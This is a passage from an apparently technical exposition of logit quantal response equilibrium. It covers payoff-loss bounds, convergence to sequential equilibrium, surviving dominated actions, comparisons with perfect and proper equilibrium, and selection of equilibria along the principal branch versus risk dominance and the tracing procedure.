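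With two strategies and λ = 100, the upper bound on the loss is 0.0069 payoff units. With 1,024 strategies it is 0.069, only ten times as high, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. The actual loss is smaller than the bound. For two strategies it never exceeds about 0.28/λ, and it peaks when the payoff gap is about 1.28/λ. The loss falls on either side of that peak because mistakes become rarer as the gap widens and each mistake loses less as it narrows.

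The ceiling limits how much players can gain by changing strategy, but a logit QRE that satisfies it can still be far from any Nash equilibrium. For example, at λ = 100, a lone player choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0.999 picks the better option with probability 0.525, although the only Nash equilibrium is to pick it for certain. Choosing almost at random lowers their expected payoff by less than 0.0005.

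In the agent form, each information set has its own ceiling, and a player who changes their whole strategy could gain at several of them. To add up the gains, let the player adopt the new strategy one information set at a time, starting with the earliest. Each switch changes the choice at one information set h while later behaviour stays as it was, which is exactly the comparison that the logit response at h makes. If h has K(h) actions, the switch therefore gains at most ln K(h)/λ, provided that play reaches h. The total gain is at most

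(1/λ) Σₕ P′(h) ln K(h),

where the sum runs over the player's information sets and P′(h) is the probability that play reaches h under the new strategy.

Under perfect recall, every decision point in the information set h follows the same earlier moves by the player who acts there. Changing those moves alters the chance of reaching h but not the relative likelihood of the points within it, so the player's beliefs at h stay the same throughout the switching.

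For a player with ten information sets and two actions at each, the total is at most 10 × 0.693/λ, or 0.069 at λ = 100. If the player never moves more than three times in one play of the game, that bound falls to 0.021. The normal-form bound is also 0.069, because the player has 1,024 plans and ln 1,024 = 10 ln 2.

The agent and normal forms give different guarantees after an unlikely move. The agent ceiling at h applies to a player who has reached h, while the normal-form ceiling applies before play starts. For a player who has reached their last information set h, the corresponding normal-form ceiling is ln K(h)/(λρ(h)), where ρ(h) is the probability that the other players' moves and chance allow play to reach h. For the incumbent in the entry game at λ = 5, this ceiling is about 3,000, although the incumbent has only 1 at stake.

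### Why agent equilibria lead to sequential equilibria

Sequential equilibrium requires consistent beliefs, meaning limits of Bayesian beliefs under fully mixed play. Its definition provides no method for constructing the required sequence of fully mixed strategies. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, collect complaints about this from several theorists, including Kreps and Wilson themselves. Agent QREs provide such a sequence automatically.

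Suppose logit AQREs bₜ converge to b* as their precisions λₜ go to infinity. Every action has positive probability in bₜ, so Bayes' rule gives beliefs μₜ at every information set. These beliefs are probabilities, so some subsequence converges to a limit μ*. The pair (b*, μ*) therefore meets the consistency requirement. It remains to show that every choice in b* is optimal given μ*.

Cao and Dang express the conditional payoff at an information set as a fraction. The numerator is the part of the player's expected payoff that comes from paths through the set, and the denominator is the probability of reaching it. Both may go to zero as λ grows, which looks like trouble for a proof that relies on continuity. Beliefs remove the difficulty. The same payoff can be written as

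U(a | h) = Σₓ μ(x | h) V(x, a),

where V(x, a) is the player's expected payoff after choosing a at the point x. This contains no division and varies continuously with b and μ, even at information sets that play stops reaching in the limit.

At each information set the log-odds are

ln(bₜ(a | h) / bₜ(c | h)) = λₜ[Uₜ(a | h) − Uₜ(c | h)].

The full λₜ multiplies the difference in conditional payoffs, however rarely play reaches h. The argument used for Nash equilibrium therefore works at every information set separately. If a is worse than c under (b*, μ*), the probability of a goes to zero.

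This shows that no single change of action is profitable, but a player might still gain by changing several later actions together. The switching argument rules this out when applied from h onwards to the profiles bₜ, where Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at every information set. A player at h who changes their whole strategy for the rest of the game gains at most (1/λₜ) Σ ln K(h′), summed over h and the player's later information sets. This bound goes to zero, and payoffs from h onwards are continuous in b and μ, so no such change is profitable under (b*, μ*). The limit is a sequential equilibrium, as Turocy's theorem states for agent QREs.

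The same argument fails for normal-form QRE because the factor ρ(h) multiplies λₜ and may shrink faster than λₜ grows, as it does in the entry game.

### A dominated action that survives

Trembling-hand perfection is slightly stronger than sequential equilibrium, and limits of agent QRE do not always satisfy it. In the following game, player 2 gets 1 more from Left than from Right, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 gets the same payoff from Top and Bottom if player 2 plays Left, but gets 1 more from Top if player 2 plays Right.

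| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom. If player 2 plays Right with any positive probability, Top is player 1's only best response, so the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is (Top, Left).

In a logit QRE, player 2 chooses Right with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which is close to exp(−λ) for large λ. Player 1's expected loss from Bottom equals this probability, so the log-odds of Top over Bottom are about λ exp(−λ). The exponential shrinks much faster than λ grows, so the log-odds go to zero and player 1's probability of choosing each action approaches 1/2.

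| λ | Probability of Right | Log-odds of Top over Bottom | Probability of Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.5001 |

There is only one QRE at each λ, so no other branch could have a different limit. In the limit, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2 and player 2 plays Left with certainty. This is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 is indifferent when player 2 never plays Right. It is also sequential, since play reaches both players' information sets, but it is not perfect.

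Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, use a game with the same structure to show that limits of noisy play can include weakly dominated actions. They credit earlier examples to Eric van Damme and to McKelvey and Palfrey. The effect also occurs when the players move in sequence with perfect information. In one such game, Top ends the game with payoffs of (1, 1), and Bottom gives the move to player 2, who chooses between (1, 1) and (0, 0). The agent QRE of this game has exactly the same probabilities as in the table.

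Player 1 loses nothing in the limit, but the way the tie breaks may affect other players' payoffs. For example, adding 10 to both of player 2's payoffs in the Top row changes none of the choice probabilities, but player 2's expected payoff becomes 6 in the logit limit and 11 in the perfect equilibrium.

The example depends on an exact tie. If Top's payoff against Left were 1.01, its log-odds would grow at least as fast as 0.01λ and Bottom's probability would go to zero. For almost all payoffs at the end points of a given tree, sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibria coincide, so limits of agent QREs are also perfect. This is less reassuring for auctions and votes, where exact ties are common because many paths lead to the same outcome. In the normal form, a limit can fail to be perfect even without a tie in the end-point payoffs. In the entry game, Fight is weakly dominated but keeps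 a probability of 1/2, even if those payoffs change slightly.

Whether the survival of weakly dominated actions in the logit limit is a defect depends on what the limit is used for. Most refinements of Nash equilibrium exclude these actions. Velez and Brown argue that this goes too far for a theory of behaviour, because experimental subjects keep choosing weakly dominated actions, even in games designed to make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. But the logit limit is a weaker standard of rationality than Selten's.

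### Equilibria that logit noise never approaches

Logit noise also excludes some Nash equilibria as limits. In the two-by-two game from the start, where both players receive 1 at (U, L) and 0 otherwise, (D, R) is a Nash equilibrium. But U is better than D whenever L has positive probability, so the row player chooses U more than half the time in every logit QRE, and the probability of D cannot approach 1. Any noise that makes better actions more likely would also exclude (D, R).

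Other exclusions depend on the speed at which the noise vanishes. In the three-player minority game, each player picks one of two sides, and a player who ends up alone on a side wins 1. If the first two players pick different sides, the third cannot win and may randomise in any way, which gives a continuum of Nash equilibria. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) proves that among the equilibria where the third player plays both sides with positive probability, only the one with equal probabilities is a limit of logit QREs. As in the game with Top and Bottom, this is because the third player can gain only if one of the others errs, and λ times the chance of an error goes to zero.

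In a game tree, logit noise can rule out a sequential equilibrium because it determines the beliefs that sequential equilibrium leaves open. One example is the earlier entry game with different payoffs, where player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not by which route.

| | Player 2 replies A | Player 2 replies B |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| X | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would answer entry with B. That reply is optimal if player 2 believes that an entrant probably took route Y. The belief is odd, since X gives player 1 a higher payoff than Y whatever player 2 does. But sequential equilibrium and trembling-hand perfection both allow it, because player 1 can tremble towards Y ten times as often as towards X.

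In an agent QRE, player 1 cannot tremble that way. If q is the probability of A, the payoff difference between X and Y is 1 + q, so X is exp(λ(1 + q)) times as likely as Y. Player 2's belief in X is then at least 1/(1 + exp(−λ)), which goes to 1 as λ grows. Player 2 therefore replies A with probability approaching 1, and entering by X gives player 1 nearly 3, compared with 2 for staying out. At λ = 2, player 1 takes X about 42 times as often as Y, and player 2 replies A with probability 0.87. Every sequence of agent QREs with λ going to infinity converges to (X, A). Small changes to the payoffs would not affect this limit, so unlike the result in the game with Top and Bottom, it does not depend on a tie between end points.

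A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium thus need not be a logit limit, as the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out shows. Nor must a logit limit be trembling-hand perfect, since the coin flip between Top and Bottom is a logit limit but is not trembling-hand perfect.

### Trembles, proper equilibrium and payoff shocks

Roger Myerson proposed proper equilibrium in 1978 to deal with implausible trembles like the one towards Y. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) compares it with Selten's perfect equilibrium. In an ε-perfect profile, every strategy that is not a best response has probability at most ε. In an ε-proper profile, every strategy is at most ε times as likely as any better one. Both profiles are fully mixed, and perfect and proper equilibria are their respective limits as ε goes to zero.

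| Approach | What determines the error rates | How fast errors vanish | Response to others' rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfect | The analyst, who may use any sequence that supports the equilibrium | Any speed, whatever the mistake costs | Non-best replies must vanish, however small the loss |
| Proper | The analyst, subject to Myerson's ordering | Any speed, with worse mistakes vanishing faster | Worse replies become negligible beside better ones, however small the loss |
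| Harsanyi's payoff shocks | A fixed distribution of shocks, scaled down towards zero | Depends on the tails of the distribution | A player's own shock can outweigh a small loss |
| Logit | The payoffs and λ | The odds of a mistake equal exp(−λ × loss) | Log-odds equal λ × loss |

When payoff differences stay above some fixed amount, logit errors eventually satisfy Myerson's ordering, because exp(−λ × loss) falls below any ε as λ grows. Proper equilibrium and agent QRE therefore both rule out the belief in Y. They differ when the payoff difference itself shrinks to zero. In the game with Top and Bottom at λ = 10, an ε-proper profile with ε = 0.01 would make Bottom at most a hundredth as likely as Top, whereas the logit rule makes the two equally likely to within 0.05%.

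In Selten's and Myerson's definitions, players take account of their opponents' errors however rare they become. A logit player's sensitivity to those errors is limited by λ, which also determines how often the opponents err. In this game, the errors become rare too quickly for the increase in λ to compensate.

The speed, and therefore the limit, depends on the tails of the shock distribution. Gumbel and normal shocks both have thin tails, and under both player 1 chooses Top with probability 1/2 in the limit. If the difference between a player's two shocks, before scaling by 1/λ, instead has a standard Cauchy distribution, its tail probabilities shrink only in proportion to 1/x, and player 2 chooses Right with probability close to 1/(πλ). Multiplying this probability by λ gives 1/π instead of zero, so player 1 chooses Top with probability about 0.60 in the limit. With even heavier tails,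 the probability of Top goes to 1, and player 1 no longer plays the dominated action in the limit.

Velez and Brown prove that if the shocks may have any distribution, and choices need only converge to best responses, the limits of quantal response equilibria include every Nash equilibrium. They include even (D, R), which is supported by shocks that favour the worse action. The limits can rule out some Nash equilibria because better actions are required to be more likely.

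An *empirical* equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is a limit of behaviour in which a player chooses one action more often than another only when it pays more. All proper equilibria and all logit limits are empirical equilibria. But whenever some player has at least three actions, there are payoffs for which an empirical equilibrium is not a limit of logit QREs, or even of QREs from a much wider class of shock models that respect the payoff ordering. The logit formula therefore excludes some equilibria that are consistent with players choosing better actions more often, and anyone who relies on those exclusions needs a reason to believe that the noise has the particular form logit assumes.

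### Adding trembles to the logit rule

One way to remove dominated actions is to combine logit choice with Selten's trembles. Chen and Dang (2020), in *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium*, extended logit QRE to a perturbed game and constructed a smooth path that leads to a perfect equilibrium. Cao, Chen and Dang, in *A Variant of the Logistic Quantal Response Equilibrium*, developed a variant for the same purpose, and Hou applied the approach to extensive-form games.

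In Hou's version, player i chooses plan s with probability proportional to

σᵢ⁰(s) exp(λuᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ)), where π = (1 − tε₀)σ + tη.

The profile σ⁰ is a fully mixed starting point, and if it is uniform, the factor σᵢ⁰(s) cancels. The other change is that players respond to π rather than to their opponents' actual play σ, where π mixes σ with a perturbation η that gives every plan positive weight. For each player, these weights add up to a small number ε₀. The parameter t falls from 1 to 0 as λ rises from 0 to infinity.

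The perturbation ensures that player 1 gives positive probability to Right, the action that makes Top better than Bottom. In a simple version, player 1 responds as if player 2 chose by a fair coin flip with probability t and otherwise followed their strategy. Player 1 then assigns Right a probability of at least t/2, so the log-odds of Top over Bottom are at least λt/2. At λ = 100 and t = 0.1 this bound is 5, so player 1 chooses Top with probability at least 0.993, compared with 0.5 in ordinary logit QRE. At λ = 10,000 and t = 0.01 the bound is 50.

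The trembles have to vanish slowly enough. If t were equal to 1/λ, the log-odds would approach 1/2 and the probability of Top would approach only 0.62. In some games the trembles must vanish even more slowly. If Bottom did worse than Top only when two opponents erred at once, its expected loss would be of order t², and λt² would have to grow without bound. Hou therefore links λ to t so that the errors in players' responses vanish faster than the perturbation. In the limit, players in effect best respond exactly to opponents who still tremble, as Selten's definition requires.

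Normal-form perfection does not guarantee a sequential equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can stay out, for a payoff of 2, or enter. If player 1 enters, player 2 can stop the game, for payoffs of (1, 1), or return the move to player 1, who chooses between (3, 2) and (0, 0). Under backward induction, player 1 enters, player 2 returns the move and player 1 chooses (3, 2). But "stay out" and "stop" also form a perfect equilibrium of the normal form, because stopping is player 2's best response if player 1 trembles towards "enter, then choose (0, 0)" more often than towards "enter, then choose (3, 2)". Agent QRE rules this out without any added trembles, since player 1 compares 3 with 0 when making the last move. Proper equilibrium also rules it out, since the plan that ends in (0, 0) is the worse of the two mistakes and must therefore be rarer.

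## The branch that starts from uniform play and the equilibrium it selects

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and more than one of them may be a limit of logit QREs. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed selecting one by starting from uniform play at λ = 0 and following a continuous path of logit QREs. In almost all games this path, called the principal branch, ends at one Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium.

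### The shape of the logit correspondence

Consider a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B. They get 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Against an opponent who chooses A with probability x, A pays 3x and B pays 2(1 − x), a difference of 5x − 2. Each player's probability of A rises with the other's, so the two probabilities must be equal in any logit QRE, and they solve

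x = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5x − 2))).

At λ = 0 the only solution is x = 1/2. The solution is also unique when λ is below 0.8. The slope of the right-hand side in x is at most 5λ/4, which is then less than 1, so the logit responses to two different values of x are closer together than the values themselves, and the two values cannot both equal their own responses. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, applies this contraction argument to any finite game. The bound is conservative, since this game has a single logit QRE until λ reaches about 1.38.

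Rearranging the equation gives λ = ln(x/(1 − x))/(5x − 2), so one can draw the whole correspondence by choosing values of x and computing λ. This works because, as Bland and Turocy note, any profile other than uniform play is a logit QRE for at most one value of λ.

| λ | Pr(A) on the principal branch | Pr(A) at the other logit QREs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | none |
| 1 | 0.94 | none |
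| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.26 and 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.36 and 0.003 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.4 and 0 |

The principal branch leads to (A, A). The other solutions lie on a second curve, which has a turning point at λ ≈ 1.38 and x ≈ 0.175. From there one arm goes to (B, B) and the other to the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 0.4.

Most games have a correspondence of this kind. One curve, the principal branch, runs from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium. Any other curve that reaches a Nash equilibrium connects it to a different one, with at least one turning point on the way. There may also be closed loops. The number of logit QREs at a given λ is therefore almost always odd. The principal branch crosses that λ an odd number of times because it starts on one side and ends on the other, while loops and curves with both ends at infinity cross it an even number of times.

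In the agent form of an extensive-form game, the principal branch ends at a sequential equilibrium. Games with perfect information have no other branches, because there is exactly one agent QRE at every λ, but games with imperfect information may have others.

### What "almost all games" leaves out

In every game, some connected set of logit QREs links uniform play to a Nash equilibrium, but in exceptional games this set may fork. Zhang (2016) proved in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* that for almost all payoffs the set is a single smooth curve. This holds for logit and for any other sufficiently smooth response rule in which better actions are more likely and the probability of worse actions goes to zero as the noise does. The proof treats the QRE conditions as a system of equations in p and λ. If the system's matrix of derivatives has full rank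 at every solution, the solutions near any one of them form a smooth curve. The payoff tables for which this fails have measure zero, so drawing a table at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one.

The small tree introduced at the start is an exception when player 2 cannot see player 1's move. Two more solutions split off from uniform play at λ = 1, so someone following the branch could continue in any of three directions.

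A small change in payoffs removes the fork. Suppose player 1 gets an extra 0.1 for choosing X, and player 2 gets an extra 0.1 for choosing A. The principal branch then bends smoothly towards (X, A), and at λ = 1 the probability of X is already 0.75 instead of 0.50. The other solutions form a separate curve with a turning point at λ ≈ 1.21. If the bonuses went to Y and B instead, the branch would lead to (Y, B). The selection is therefore well defined on either side of the game with the fork, but close to that game a tiny error in measuring the payoffs could reverse the selection.

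Exceptional games are rare among random payoff tables but common among the games people write down, which are often symmetric. In one of Zhang's examples, two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. On the branch, both players choose each action with equal probability until λ = 2, where the branch forks towards all three Nash equilibria. To handle symmetric games, Zhang follows only the logit QREs in which all players use the same strategy. For almost all symmetric games, this again gives a single curve, ending at a symmetric equilibrium. In the example, that is the equilibrium in which both players randomize evenly, although either pure equilibrium would give each player twice the expected payoff.

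Harris, McCallum and Harré (2026), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, proved that folds and cusps are the only bifurcations that occur in games with two players and two actions each. At a fold, two logit QREs merge and disappear, as at the turning points above. At a cusp, two lines of folds meet. The fork in the small tree passes through a cusp.

They also found that a game with one Nash equilibrium, even a prisoner's dilemma, can have several logit QREs at intermediate λ. Suppose two players get 25 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 46 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting gains 21 if the other player cooperates but only 1 if the other defects. At λ = 0.75 there is a logit QRE in which both cooperate with probability 0.10. There are two more in which one player cooperates with probability 0.30 and the other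 with probability 0.005. The second player almost always defects because the first cooperates often enough to make defection valuable, and the first often cooperates by mistake because doing so against a defector loses only 1. These lopsided equilibria split off from the symmetric one at λ ≈ 0.35 and rejoin it at λ ≈ 3.1. Harris and colleagues call such a pair of opposed forks a "pleated loop". Every path through the loop leads to mutual defection as λ goes to infinity.

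### The entry game's second branch

In the normal form of the entry game, the principal branch leads to the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would accommodate with probability 1/2. The other solutions for the probabilities of In (p) and Accommodate (q) form a curve with a turning point at λ ≈ 2.88, where p ≈ 0.72 and q ≈ 0.89. Each pair in the table gives p first, then q.

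| λ | Principal branch | Second branch, upper arm | Second branch, lower arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.93 | 0.58, 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.00005, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.28, 0.80 |
| 10 | near 0, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.14, 0.80 |
| 100 | near 0, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.016, 0.83 |
| Limit | Out, 1/2 | In, 1 | Out, 5/6 |

The upper arm approaches the subgame perfect equilibrium. On the lower arm, the probability of entry p falls to zero in proportion to 1/λ, so the incumbent's effective precision λp converges to ln 5 (about 1.61), whereas it falls to zero on the principal branch. At that precision the incumbent accommodates with probability q = 5/6, which leaves the entrant indifferent. Staying out is a Nash equilibrium for every q up to 5/6, but of these equilibria only those with q = 1/2 and q = 5/6 are logit limits.

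Zhang analyses a game with the same structure, in which one player decides whether to contribute to a public good and the other decides whether to pay to punish a free rider. Contributing corresponds to staying out, and punishing to fighting. Using an approximation to the QRE equations, Zhang finds that when contributing and punishing each cost 1, the branch ends at contribution if the fine is above 4. In the entry game, this means the selected equilibrium changes when the entrant's payoff from being fought is −3. Solving the logit equations directly gives a slightly lower threshold, between −3.1 and −3.2.

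Near the switch, the principal branch can change direction. With a fight payoff of −3, the entrant's probability of staying out rises from 0.50 to about 0.70 near λ = 1.7, then falls to 0 as λ goes to infinity. Extrapolating from the branch up to λ = 1.7 would therefore predict the wrong equilibrium.

With a payoff of −3.1, λ rises along the branch to about 2.31, falls back to 2.26, and then rises steadily as the branch approaches In. For λ between 2.26 and 2.31, all three logit QREs lie on the principal branch. If the players' precision λ rose slowly past 2.31, the probability of entry would have to jump from about 0.28 to 0.62. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes such jumps. With a payoff of −3.2, the branch ends at Out.

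### Risk dominance in two-by-two games

In the coordination game with payoffs of 3 and 2, the branch moves towards A from the start, because A has an expected payoff of 1.5 against uniform play and B has 1. The probability x of playing A cannot return to 1/2 along the branch, since the logit response to x = 1/2 gives A a probability above 1/2 at every positive λ. The only Nash equilibrium with x above 1/2 is (A, A), so the branch must end there.

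The branch can lead to an equilibrium that pays both players less than another equilibrium would. Suppose two hunters can each chase a stag, which pays 4 if both do it and 0 to anyone who tries alone, or a hare, which always pays 3. Both hunters do better if they both hunt stag. But against an opponent who chooses either animal with equal probability, hunting stag pays 2 on average and hunting hare pays 3, so the branch leads to both hunting hare.

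Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance gives the same answer in both games. In a two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Hare is risk dominant because its losses are 3 and 3, for a product of 9, while stag's are 1 and 1. The idea is that players who are unsure which equilibrium the others expect have more reason to stick with the one where deviating alone would lose them more.

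Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, stated that in two-by-two games the principal branch converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium for any quantal response rule that satisfies a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that better actions are more likely. The result holds for symmetric coordination games, but Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that it does not hold in general. According to Zhang's thesis, Turocy's proof used a stronger condition than risk dominance, requiring each player's equilibrium action to be a best reply to an opponent who plays both actions with equal probability.

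The logit branch that starts from uniform play can select an equilibrium that is not risk dominant. Suppose two players get (4, 2) if both choose A, (7, 1) if both choose B, and zero otherwise. The equilibrium (A, A) is risk dominant because its product of deviation losses is 8, compared with 7 for (B, B), but the branch leads to (B, B).

| λ | Player 1's probability of A | Player 2's probability of A |
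|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.12 |

Player 2 would rather coordinate on A, and at first moves slightly towards it. But player 1 has more at stake and so responds more sharply at the same λ. As player 1 moves to B, player 2 follows.

Two sums help predict the outcome. Let Dᵢ be player i's payoff from A minus the payoff from B when the opponent plays each action with probability 1/2, and let Sᵢ be the sum of player i's deviation losses at the two pure equilibria. In this game D₁ = −1.5, D₂ = 0.5, S₁ = 11 and S₂ = 3. A positive sum in the table favours (A, A).

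| Criterion | Sum | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Risk dominance | D₁/S₁ + D₂/S₂ | 0.03 |
| Total advantage against uniform play | D₁ + D₂ | −1 |
| Zhang's approximation to the branch | D₁/√S₁ + D₂/√S₂ | −0.16 |

Zhang proved that if risk dominance and the total advantage favour the same equilibrium, the branch leads to that equilibrium. This holds for logit and for a wide class of other noise distributions, provided that both players have the same distribution. The two criteria always agree if S₁ = S₂. When they disagree, the approximation in the last row usually identifies the equilibrium that the branch selects. In one family of games, the logit selection switches from one equilibrium to the other at a parameter value of 0.6005, while the approximation switches at 0.6 and risk dominance at 0.7.

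Zhang and Hofbauer also give a version that is easy to remember. For each equilibrium, the square roots of the two deviation losses are added, and the equilibrium with the larger sum is selected. Here √4 + √2 = 3.41 and √7 + √1 = 3.65, so the rule correctly predicts (B, B). It is exact for one kind of noise, which Harsanyi introduced in 1973, and approximate for logit.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, arrived at the same conditions without following a path. They considered every response rule that both players share and that depends only on payoff differences, not on how actions are labeled. They proved that a profile in a two-action game can arise from some such rule if and only if each player chooses their better action more than half the time and the player with the larger expected payoff difference does so with higher probability. These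 conditions define a region in the square of possible profiles. If the part of the region connected to uniform play contains only one Nash equilibrium, every rule in the class that selects an equilibrium must select that one.

This is stronger support than a logit calculation alone, because the answer does not depend on the exact form of the noise. But it applies only when the criteria agree. In the game with payoffs of (4, 2) and (7, 1), the region connects uniform play to more than one equilibrium, so the selection depends on a specific model of noise, including the assumption that λ is the same for both players. Doubling only player 2's payoffs would not affect risk dominance but could affect the branch.

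### Larger games

When each player has three actions, the branch can end at an equilibrium that neither risk dominance nor the best reply to uniform play would suggest. Zhang's thesis gives an example with a symmetric two-player game. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
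| Action 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Action 1 is the best reply whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time, so it satisfies a common extension of risk dominance to larger games. Action 3 is the best reply to uniform play, which is where the logit branch starts, but the branch ends with both players choosing action 2.

Action 3 gains at first because its payoff against uniform play is 3, while the other two actions get 2.67. As action 3 becomes more likely, action 2 benefits more than action 1, because its payoff against action 3 is 3 and action 1's is 2. Action 1 then fades. Once only actions 2 and 3 matter, action 2 is better as long as the opponent plays it more than a third of the time, and by then the opponent does.

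Zhang gives a sufficient condition for the branch in a symmetric two-player game to end with both players choosing a particular action. The condition requires that both players choosing this action is a Nash equilibrium, and that the action does better than each alternative whenever the opponent chooses uniformly from a set containing the action and that alternative. The example fails the test because no action beats both of the others in all these comparisons.

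Adding a strictly dominated action can also change which equilibrium the branch selects. In another of Zhang's examples, action 1 pays 5 against action 1 and 2 against action 2, while action 2 pays 1 and 4 against the same actions. The branch leads to action 1. Zhang then adds a third action that pays 0, 2 and 6 against actions 1, 2 and 3, while actions 1 and 2 pay 0 and 7 against it. The third action always pays less than action 2, so no Nash equilibrium uses it. But uniform play now includes it a third of the time, and action 2 does very well against it, so the branch leads to action 2 instead. Zhang proved that adding one suitable dominated action can make the branch end at any chosen strict symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game.

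### Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure also follows a path to one Nash equilibrium, but without noise. Players start with a prior, a fixed guess about how the others will play. As t rises from 0 to 1, each player chooses an exact best reply to a mixture with weight 1 − t on the prior and t on the others' actual strategies. At t = 1 everyone is replying only to actual play, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. *A Differentiable Homotopy to Compute Nash Equilibria of n-Person Games* (2001) shows that the path is unique in almost all games.

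Players on the logit branch have correct beliefs throughout but respond to them imprecisely, whereas players in the tracing procedure best-respond to beliefs that are partly wrong until the procedure ends.

In the game with payoffs of (4, 2) and (7, 1), suppose the tracing procedure starts from a uniform prior. At t = 0, player 1 chooses B, which has an expected payoff of 3.5, compared with 2 for A. Player 2 chooses A, which has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 for B. As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's current choice, until one of them switches. Player 1 switches to A once the believed probability that player 2 chooses A reaches 7/11. That belief is (1 + t)/2, so the switch comes at t = 3/11, or about 0.27. Player 2 would switch to B when the believed probability that player 1 chooses A fell to 1/3, at t = 1/3. Player 1 therefore switches first, and the procedure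 ends at (A, A), the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The logit branch led to (B, B) from the same uniform starting point. A logit response depends on how much better an action is, so player 1's larger stakes affect the branch. The tracing procedure uses exact best replies, which depend only on which action is better, so multiplying one player's payoffs by ten would not change it. Harsanyi and Selten derived the prior from a separate argument about what players should expect before they know which equilibrium to play, so it is not uniform in general.

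### Games that continue indefinitely

Both procedures extend to stochastic games, in which players move repeatedly and their actions affect which situation, or state, they face next. A typical example is two firms that invest each year and compete with the capacity they have built. The game tree may be infinite, so theorists usually look for strategies that depend only on the current state.

In a logit Markov QRE, player i's value for action a in state s is

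uᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

where rᵢ is the expected payoff this period, δ is the discount factor, P gives the probabilities of next period's state s′, and Vᵢ(s′) is what the player can expect from then on. The others' current choices are averaged out in rᵢ and P. As in agent QRE, Vᵢ includes the effects of everyone's future mistakes, the player's own among them. Logit choice in each state then closes the system.

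A logit Markov QRE exists in every finite discounted stochastic game. A branch leads from uniform play at λ = 0 to a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice is optimal in every state. The exceptional cases found in one-shot games remain, since a one-shot game is a stochastic game that never reaches a second decision. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) developed a version of the tracing procedure for stochastic games. They add a logarithmic penalty that keeps every action's probability positive, which makes the path smooth and guarantees convergence in all games of this class, including the exceptional ones.

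### Reasons to play the selected equilibrium

The most natural way to defend the logit selection is to interpret λ as a measure of experience. Beginners know little about the payoffs and choose almost at random. As they observe results, they estimate the payoffs better, λ rises, and play follows the branch. Zhang cites experiments in which estimates of λ usually rose as subjects gained experience.

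This is a reasonable account of players who start with no idea what to do and learn slowly at about the same rate, but it does not cover players who already have expectations. In the first coordination game there are three logit QREs once λ exceeds about 1.38, and two firms that have used standard B for years could be at the one near (B, B), with beliefs just as accurate as those on the principal branch. The definition of QRE also does not include any process of adjustment. It requires beliefs to be correct at every λ, even for beginners who are supposed to know almost nothing. Where the branch turns back, as in the entry game with a fight payoff of −3.1, gradual learning could not follow it.

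Uniform play at λ = 0 is also a convention. It gives every listed action equal probability regardless of payoffs, so it depends on which actions the analyst lists. In Zhang's example, removing a dominated action makes the branch end at a different equilibrium. A player who would never consider that action has no reason to start by choosing it a third of the time.

In his foreword to Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book, Robert Aumann gave a more general reason to want a selection rule. He argued that Nash equilibrium makes sense only if each player knows what the others will do, and that a theory that recommends several equilibria doesn't give players that knowledge. This argument supports any selection rule that everybody knows, so the tracing procedure would serve as well as the logit branch. But the players must use the same rule. In the game with payoffs of (4, 2) and (7, 1), a player who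 follows the logit branch chooses B, an opponent who follows the tracing procedure chooses A, and both get nothing.

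## Following the branch numerically to compute an equilibrium

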